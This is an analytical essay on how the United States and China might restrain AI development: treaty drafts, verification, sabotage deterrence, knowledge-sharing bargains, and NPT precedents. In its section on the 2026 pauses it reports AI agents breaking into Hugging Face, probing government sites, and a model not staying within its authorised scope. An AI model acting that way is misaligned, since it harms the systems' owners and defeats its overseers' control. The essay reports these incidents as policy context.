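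Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed its principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. One principle is to prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Another is total research transparency. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 writes that this means frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. That would weaken one motive for racing, since no country could keep a better method to itself. It would also give those methods to every excluded state, so it would be safe only with tight control of chips. MIRI's draft instead forbids members to publish prohibited research.

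Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the plan would start with the United States and China and then widen, with each state regulating its own companies. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that chips would eventually carry software that lets either country stop them at any time. If the agreement broke down, each country could then prevent the other from racing ahead on chips that had the software.

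MacAskill would ask much less of the leaders. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month and host a convention once a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, declared that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, its spread, new weapons, resources in space and other matters, but the United States would probably make the final decisions.

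The United States could accept this pause more easily than the others could. If Finke's estimate of the lead still held, it would be about six months ahead of China even if China ignored the pause. But the plan guarantees only one month, although MacAskill hopes the delegates would extend it if they needed more time. He accepts that the pause would come too late if AI took off within days or weeks. The resulting treaties might also be hard to enforce if the United States soon held all the power.

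| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the leaders | Cap of 10^24 operations, plus research bans | Slower joint progress, with a pause in 2035 | Pause when an intelligence explosion begins |
| Duration | Possibly decades | Until about 2040 | One month, unless extended |
| Who decides | The United States and China, unanimously | Each government regulates its own companies within the deal | Mainly the United States |
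| Other states | Same caps for members, no chips for non-members | Join after the two leaders | May attend if they also pause |

Plan A offers more to a government that wants the benefits of advanced AI, but requires harder decisions for longer. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make computing visible and, if necessary, destroy it, but has no procedures for making decisions. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on when a system was safe enough to build on, and they might sincerely disagree. Under MIRI's draft, a disagreement about whether to loosen the limits would leave them in force.

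### The lack of precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept such limits. They claim that major powers have never limited the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a substitute. They discuss three treaties that might seem to refute this.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons as well as their possession. But the United States had already given them up in 1969, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons, which were more predictable and at least as frightening. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but land- and submarine-based missiles could already reach the same targets. The ABM Treaty comes closer to a counterexample because it banned the development of whole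 classes of missile defence, including those based in space. But missile defences worked poorly at the time, and each superpower could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

Nuclear test bans may be exceptions, since testing is part of developing a weapon. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the superpowers kept testing underground. In 1974 they agreed to keep these tests below 150 kilotons. MIRI's researchers cite this limit as a precedent for a compute cap, but by then both sides had less use for very large warheads. The end of testing in the 1990s is a stronger example, because it made new designs harder to develop. The United States stopped in 1992 and China in 1996. But both kept the designs they had already tested, and computer simulation replaced some of the tests.

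The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better counterexample. It limited the size of battleships, which were among the most powerful weapons of their time, and made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Governments put some of the money saved into cruisers, which the treaty restricted less, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. But the limits on battleships had lasted about fourteen years by then, longer than the ten-year delay in Plan A.

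Emery-Xu and colleagues could correctly reply that cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers were substitutes, but most weapons have a substitute of some kind, which makes their claim hard to disprove. The history does show that limits are easier to agree on when each side has another way to protect itself.

Whether AI fits the pattern depends on what superintelligence could do. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power can stay secure while its rival leads in AI, then nuclear weapons are a substitute for the most important military use of AI, and limits on AI may be at least as acceptable as limits on missile defence were. Existing AI systems could also provide some of the economic benefits of superintelligence. But if governments expect superintelligence to disarm a nuclear power, then superintelligence has no substitute, and the record gives little reason to expect an agreement.

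### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that states would have good reason to limit superintelligence even without a precedent, because a race would endanger the winner too. They assume, as people who favour racing usually do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A state about to lose would then have a strong motive to attack before it was too late. Haste would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. If the winner kept control, its leaders would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

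Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather keep a joint limit than race, provided it trusts the other to comply.

Some simple algebra shows how much danger leaders would have to expect. Suppose a state that secretly broke the limit would be certain to win the race. A safe victory would be worth V, a catastrophe would cost L, and keeping the limit is worth M. If the state's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at p, they do better to keep the limit when

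M > (1 − p)V − pL, which means p > (V − M)/(V + L).

With invented values of 100 for V and L and 60 for M, the leaders would keep the limit only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 20%. MIRI's researchers say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. At 10%, the leaders would still cheat unless they put the loss from a catastrophe above 300, three times the value of a safe victory. Most people would probably rate extinction much worse than that, but a government might not if it regarded defeat by its rival as nearly as bad. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and a leader who agreed with him would have no reason to cheat in this example.

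The result depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is, whatever the real chance. If the real chance were 50% and a president thought it was 5%, that president would still want to race. Each government must also believe that the other is worried. Suppose Beijing put the danger at 30% but thought Washington put it at 2%. Beijing would expect Washington to cheat, and might break the agreement itself to avoid coming second. Leaders don't all have to fear the same thing. One who dismissed the idea of rogue AI might still hold back for fear of starting a war.

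MIRI's researchers wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but the researchers expect that to change as leaders come to understand the risk. They suggest that the two countries start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. Later the countries would tell each other about major training runs, and then test inspection methods together before signing binding limits. Each step would give both countries some evidence of whether the other was serious while they still had little to lose.

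### Verification between rivals

The United States and China would have to watch each other much more closely than they watched most excluded states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring resources outside the controls, detecting any capacity that is already outside them, and preventing controlled capacity from escaping. A country with few advanced chips can't train a frontier model if nobody sells it the hardware, so the first task matters most for such countries. The leaders already have the hardware, so an agreement between them depends mainly on the other two tasks.

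Other states would also have less time to respond to cheating. The limit is secure only if inspectors can detect the project and other states can stop it before the cheat builds a dangerous system. MIRI's researchers think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if existing chips and chip factories were gone. A country with working data centres might need only months.

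Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would discover a five-year project 99.8% of the time but a six-month project only 47% of the time. To discover the six-month project 95% of the time, they would need a 39% chance each month, and a higher one if they also needed time to stop it.

MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but aren't sure they could find one with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. At the speed the researchers assume for these chips, one undetected site with 1,000 of them could complete 10^24 operations, the draft's cap, in 12 days and 10^25 in about four months.

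Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share of chips that governments could trace under Plan A at 98.5%. If the world had 20 million H100 equivalents, for example, 300,000 would be untraced. They would probably belong to many different owners at first, but a determined government could collect them. *additional research for plan a*, written by the plan's own team, acknowledges that substantial uncertainty remains about covert projects.

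*Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if the world keeps making chips during a long pause, a secret project can use the added computing power to move past the frozen frontier sooner. Suppose a project using 1% of a country's computing power would need two years to make the next advance when the pause begins. If the country's computing power doubled every year, then five years later the same 1% could do it in less than a month. An inspection system that was good enough in the first year might be useless by the fifth. To address this problem, MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

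Inspectors would have to watch people and existing AI systems as well as chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier work. Inspectors may be able to interview many of these people and track where they work, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, an agreement would also have to monitor how people ran them. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement may be out of date, since by May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of METR's tests.

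Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras with present technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Remote monitoring would be less intrusive, but MIRI's researchers expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Great powers have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production sites, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. But those governments were giving up weapons they no longer valued much, and no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

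Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't remove the need for trust. Each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust its rival not to use inspections for spying.

Spying is a greater problem for AI than it was for missiles. An inspector could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build one. Under MIRI's draft, anyone planning a training run in the middle band must show inspectors all of its code and data, which is most of what someone would need to know to build the model. The inspectors could not take copies, but they could remember what they read. A halt would make such secrets less valuable, because neither country could use them in a large training run while the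 halt lasted. If the leaders agreed only on a common pace, each would have more to lose by letting the other's inspectors in.

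## Restraint without agreed limits

The United States and China might hold back without agreeing on a cap or admitting each other's inspectors. Each might expect the other to sabotage an attempt to pull decisively ahead, or the leader might share some discoveries with the follower in return for restraint. One side might also slow down alone, as two American companies briefly did in 2026.

### Deterrence by sabotage

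In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would treat weak and strong actors differently, much as a two-tier treaty does. They want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors" by tracking advanced chips and guarding trained models against theft. They think a voluntary moratorium among great powers would fail, because armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger the moratorium and neither side could verify the other's restraint. They rely instead on the fear of sabotage to restrain these states.

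They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that saw a rival bidding for dominance, or risking loss of control, would try to stop the project. It might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. If both governments expected this, neither would gain much from bidding for dominance.

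In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney restate the argument as it applies when the United States leads. According to this argument, China would rather risk a war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. The two would therefore settle for slower development, probably through negotiation.

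The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the standoff between two states that each have a secure second strike. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM closely resembles it. They credit some of their objections to a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. The table lists the main differences.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
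|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The enemy launches its missiles | The rival moves gradually towards superintelligence |
| Visibility | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Outsiders may see a data centre but not what it is running |
| Effect | Surviving weapons would almost certainly devastate the attacker | An attack might only delay the project |
| Escalation | The enemy has already started a nuclear war | The saboteur is the first to use force |

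Hendrycks has suggested as a trigger what he calls an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by Abecassis that MIRI published as the author's own view, objects that a recursion might go much faster. By that stage, very little might separate an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

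Developers would also approach the trigger in small steps. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. They can also keep improving it after the main training run. A rival would struggle to say which of these steps justified an attack. In comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defenders of MAIM reply that governments could refine their red lines over time through official and unofficial talks.

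### What saboteurs could see and stop

A government can't respond to a bid for dominance it hasn't noticed, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. False alarms could be as serious as missed projects. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 90% of real bids but also 10% of ordinary projects. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, and a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

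Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular. A state needs inspections to tell when a rival has crossed the line, but to get them it would have to threaten to punish a crossing it cannot yet detect. It could threaten other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have strong reason to resist such blackmail.

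Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. Developers watch a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Chips of different makes, spread across many sites and operators, would be even harder to disable at once. Abecassis has yet to see sabotage halt AI development in the war games *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

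Slowing progress has some value. If sabotage cut each side's rate of progress by a third, capability that had doubled every four months would double every six. Both countries would have slowed down without an agreement, but relations would be hostile and there would be no assurance that sabotage would stop either of them at the end.

Deterrence needs more than a delay when the prize is large. Suppose a government values a successful bid at 100, the project costs 10, and a failed bid brings no other loss. The government will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If the chance is only 50%, the bid still has an expected value of 40, so the rival must threaten further harm to outweigh that gain. Strategists would call this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the action succeeds.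 Abecassis considers punishment more dangerous because it is more likely to escalate. However, leaders often dislike gambles, and some might refuse this one even though its expected value is positive.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

China would have to be willing to attack American property in peacetime, over an activity that most of the world considers normal. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be more provocative than a cyberattack.

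Chinese leaders would also be unsure what sabotage would prevent. Suppose they thought an American project had a 20% chance of ending in domination, and that sabotage would halve that chance. If they considered war just as bad as domination, they would hold back whenever sabotage raised the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. Washington could make the same calculation and treat the threat of sabotage as a bluff.

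The United States could go further and defy the threat. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would promise massive retaliation, strengthen its data centres and hide the state of its research. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than sabotage without clear red lines. An American president might also find it politically hard to make concessions that looked like giving in to blackmail.

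Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If so, governments will threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they should prepare measures that keep the threats stable. The defenders who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggest that governments could concentrate their computing power in a few large sites, be open about how they use it, and deliberately leave the sites vulnerable.

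That advice conflicts with non-proliferation, because defences that keep terrorists from stealing a model also keep out a rival's hackers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival could instead attack a data centre's power supply, though this might also black out a city. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists energy infrastructure among the possible targets.

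Two RAND proposals would reduce the fear of coming second in an AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly so that conflict does not disrupt American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience fits well with Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence, but a country that felt safe could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

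Abecassis would keep the threats but move the trigger much earlier, to when a country makes advanced chips or gathers computing power in data centres. These activities are far easier for other countries to monitor than an AI research project is. A trigger that early would hold back useful AI along with superintelligence, so the result would be close to a universal halt enforced by threats.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

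A laggard might also hold back in return for some benefit. Stafford and Trager model a race between a leader and a laggard that lasts for an unknown number of periods. Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, and each period goes as follows.

1. Both states decide whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which adds a unit to that state's knowledge. It may also cause an accident or other failure that harms both states.
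3. A discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on the winner receives a benefit every period and the loser bears a cost.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Knowledge also benefits the states while the race lasts. They split the value of what both know equally, and the leader keeps all the value of what only it knows. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. At that value, if the leader has 10 units and the laggard has 8, the laggard gets 3.6 per period, half the value of the 8 units both know. The leader gets the same 3.6 plus 1.8 for its two extra units, or 5.4.

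Now the leader makes another discovery. If it gives the laggard one older unit, the leader will earn 5.85 and the laggard 4.05. If it gives nothing, it will earn 6.3 and the laggard will stay at 3.6. Sharing the unit reduces the leader's earnings by 0.45 in every later period, so it will share only to avoid a larger loss.

The bargain avoids a race. The leader hands over one older unit of technology after every discovery, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and it keeps that last discovery to itself. The laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested. If each state's research caused a failure in 5% of periods, the bargain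 would halve the expected number of failures.

The laggard's ability to resume racing deters the leader from breaking the arrangement. The leader passes on one unit for each unit it discovers, so the gap between them stays constant and the laggard remains as dangerous a competitor as it was at the start.

### Why cash can fail

If the leader paid in money instead, the gap would widen with every discovery. Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was five units behind. The leader could then stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard four units behind would expect this and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee that and stop paying at three. The same reasoning applies to each smaller gap, so the two would never make the deal. One large payment in advance would be no better, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

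Cash can work if discoveries are rare, because a laggard that is one step from hopelessness can still expect many more payments and may prefer them to racing. Stafford and Trager find cases where cash works and sharing doesn't. They find the opposite when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Letting the laggard use the leader's models through an API would probably have the same weakness as cash, since a customer doesn't learn how to build the model.

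### A gap of the right size

A larger gap between the leader and the laggard sometimes makes a bargain easier. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal. But it keeps doing research however far behind it falls if those advances are valuable. A bargain then requires the leader to want to stop that research, and a leader that is well ahead may not care enough.

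In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where the stakes in transformative AI are high, both states accept the bargain when the gap between them is two units. If the gap is one unit, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stop. If it is three or more, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Lower stakes prevent the bargain in this example. If the harm to the loser falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard will accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader will refuse at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. When the stakes are high, the leader fears a close rival enough to share with it. But if ordinary advances are valuable enough, there is no gap at which both sides will accept.

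Better monitoring would help, but the bargain can sometimes work without it. A laggard that could do research in secret may still prefer free technology from the leader if transformative AI is far away or accidents would do serious harm. If the leader could hide its discoveries, the two could agree that it will share one unit of technology at regular intervals. This arrangement is fragile because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that shares nothing is cheating or has made no new discoveries.

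### What sharing would ask of China

In the model, the laggard gives up the race entirely. China would have to leave transformative AI to the United States and accept older American technology in exchange, which would put it in much the same position as an excluded state. A government that hoped to be one of two permitted states would find this a poor offer. The offer would be even worse if China could stay seven months behind by copying and stealing, because it would then be giving up research in exchange for something it could already get easily.

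No one knows how to measure a unit of AI knowledge, so no one can say whether seven months falls in the middle range. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either would be a sharp change for Washington, which is trying to restrict the chips Chinese companies can use.

Stafford and Trager offer the NPT as a precedent. In 1958 American intelligence judged several countries capable of developing nuclear weapons within a decade, and some of them later refused to sign the treaty without access to civilian nuclear technology. They were close enough to the bomb for the superpowers to take them seriously, but not so close that they preferred to finish it. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States meant the treaty as a trade, though he agrees that other states demanded something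 in return. Under either interpretation, the superpowers were bargaining with states that would give up the weapon rather than with each other.

The bargain would also do little to slow the leader. In the model, the leader does research in every period with or without a deal, and it cannot choose how carefully to work. Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners, which seems reasonable, but their calculations don't include that benefit.

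### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose closing the gap between the two countries rather than preserving it. They reason that disarmament suits nuclear weapons because a state can spend the savings on housing or health care, whereas a state that gave up frontier AI would also lose its civilian benefits. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader can share its model and the rival catches up at once. Neither side then gains a decisive military advantage from a model they both have.

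A mere promise to share models wouldn't be credible, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both governments to back a single laboratory that stays ahead of all others. It might be formed by merging OpenAI with DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would adapt one base model into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because sharing a model wouldn't make them equal if one could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

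China would concede less under this plan than under Stafford and Trager's bargain, but the United States would concede much more, because it would give up its lead in both models and chips. The plan is also harder to enforce. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could start racing again, but the joint laboratory protects both countries only while no secret project overtakes it. The laboratory's staff would know its methods, and a government could use those methods to start a secret project that needed to be only slightly better. American and Chinese companies outside the merger would keep competing unless their governments stopped them.

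Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to take more care over safety because neither country would fear falling behind, but they don't propose a limit on its pace. With the best researchers from both countries and the world's largest stock of chips, the laboratory might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than either country would alone. A flaw in its base model would also be present in both countries' systems.

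### The pauses of 2026

The United States could also slow down on its own. Rendall and colleagues want it to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that they don't think China has joined yet. In 2026, two American companies stopped some of their work without any promise from China, though both were reacting to their own failures.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, another American developer, halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for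 several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

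The August pause required little sacrifice. If capability doubles every four months, a complete two-week standstill reduces a leader's advantage by about 8%, and OpenAI had stopped only some of its training. The September pause was a more serious commitment because it had no fixed end, but it didn't halt development across the United States. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

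### Calls to slow down, and the replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators might eventually give competitors the evidence they need to slow down together, but a company can admit evaluators and still train at full speed.

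In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Leaders behave the same way in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

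Washington did not take up the call. By 14 September President Trump had rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and leaves much to the companies (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

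Beijing agreed that month to the incident channel and the regular dialogue, neither of which limits development. Chinese companies kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental one on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). DeepSeek must have been working on it long before OpenAI announced its pause, so the timing is no evidence of how Chinese developers react when an American company slows down.

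The pauses show that a leading developer can stop, at least briefly, despite competition. But each company had a selfish reason to stop when its own systems misbehaved, because another break-in could have driven away customers and invited regulation. A company would have no such reason when its systems seemed to be working well, which is when the most dangerous overconfidence would occur. The August pauses were also short compared with the estimated seven-month American lead over China, so they did not put that lead at risk.

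A better test would be for all the leading American companies to pause for several months, with enough outside monitoring to convince Beijing that the pause was real. If Chinese developers also postponed their largest training runs, unilateral restraint could start a mutual slowdown, but if they used the time to catch up, an American government would find it much harder to pause again.

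## Whether excluded states stay in if the leaders do not hold back

If the United States and China kept racing, the states they had excluded might stop complying, and the gain from exclusion would shrink. In the follower-heavy example, where most of the danger came from eight smaller developers, excluding all eight cut the total risk from 23% to 2%. If four of them resumed work, the risk would rise to 13%.

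Non-nuclear states have been in a similar position under the NPT for more than fifty years. They have long complained that the nuclear powers do not honour Article VI, the promise to negotiate on disarmament, yet nearly all of them have kept their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Excluded states could be expected to be as patient under an AI treaty only if the non-nuclear states' reasons for patience also applied to AI.

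### The complaint about disarmament

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, which gave non-nuclear states some leverage, because they could refuse to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers accepted a set of disarmament goals in return. In 2000 the parties approved thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament. In the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found that progress on some of these steps was incomplete or nonexistent.

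Many non-nuclear states responded by writing a treaty without a top tier, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another state's, or help anyone do these things, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 more signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, as UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

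South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, chaired the conference. Its foreign minister rejected the claim that rising tensions justify delay (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). Participants affirmed that the new treaty complements the NPT (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*). These states have expressed their frustration by accepting stricter rules while staying in the NPT. Excluded states could do the same with AI by signing a universal halt among themselves, which would put moral pressure on Washington and Beijing but would not slow either.

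### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, without an agreed document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first with the last. Viet made the largest cuts to the passages on disarmament, removing criticism of the nuclear powers for expanding their arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle those powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The United States said it would have accepted the last draft. But delegates still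 disagreed over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Viet did not put it forward for adoption.

Observers disagree about why the talks collapsed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. Goodman seems right about the immediate cause, since most of the strong language on disarmament had gone before the collapse. Many non-nuclear states were apparently ready to accept the very weak text that remained, which counts against the view that they will abandon the treaty unless the nuclear powers disarm. But Viet never asked for a decision, so nobody knows whether all of them would have agreed.

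Iran's delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain, France and their allies to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation" of their obligations. A state accused of cheating is harder to isolate when it can point to the leaders' record, even if that record did not affect its own decisions.

The NPT still binds its 191 parties. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) expect it to continue with less legitimacy. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that rhetorical support remains strong but follow-through is weak. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the treaty's five nuclear powers not to assume that other states would keep their obligations if the five did not.

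### Research on the link between disarmament and compliance

Nakamitsu's warning is a version of what scholars call the linkage hypothesis, that disarmament by the nuclear powers makes the spread of nuclear weapons less likely. Knopf describes two possible links. The leaders' weapons might directly lead another state to build its own, as Indian officials often say China's did. Or resentment might lead non-nuclear states to stop helping with enforcement, even though they would rather nobody else got the bomb. He thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect a link, because people who feel a partner has broken a bargain often refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them. Non-nuclear states have raised this complaint when asked to accept tighter inspections or limits on making nuclear fuel.

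Critics reply that regional threats and other local concerns drive states to seek nuclear weapons. Knopf answers that this is true of only some states, so some link probably exists. His reasoning doesn't show how strong the link is, and he expects the benefit of disarmament to be modest.

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the claim with data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to non-nuclear states, or how governments voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. The result held for other measures of American nuclear weapons and within subsamples of the data.

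This is good evidence against a strong link, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected. Few states have ever tried to build the bomb, so there are few cases to compare. The NPT was not in force for about 25 of the years studied, so during that time the United States had no Article VI promise to break. The Security Council is also a poor place to look for resentment among non-nuclear states, because it has only fifteen members, five of them nuclear powers. Knopf had argued three years earlier that non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep them forever, such as the US Senate's failure to ratify the test ban.

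The NPT's membership history supports Kroenig. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, while the Soviet arsenal was growing fast. These three were among the states best able to refuse, so their ratification suggests that build-up by the leaders does not strongly discourage others from complying.

Cheating by other members may matter more. The political scientist Jeff Kaplow studied nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue a weapon when more violations had occurred recently. He reasons that each state complies only if others do, and judges their intentions by the regime's record of compliance. An outside cause, such as regional tension, might also produce several violations close together.

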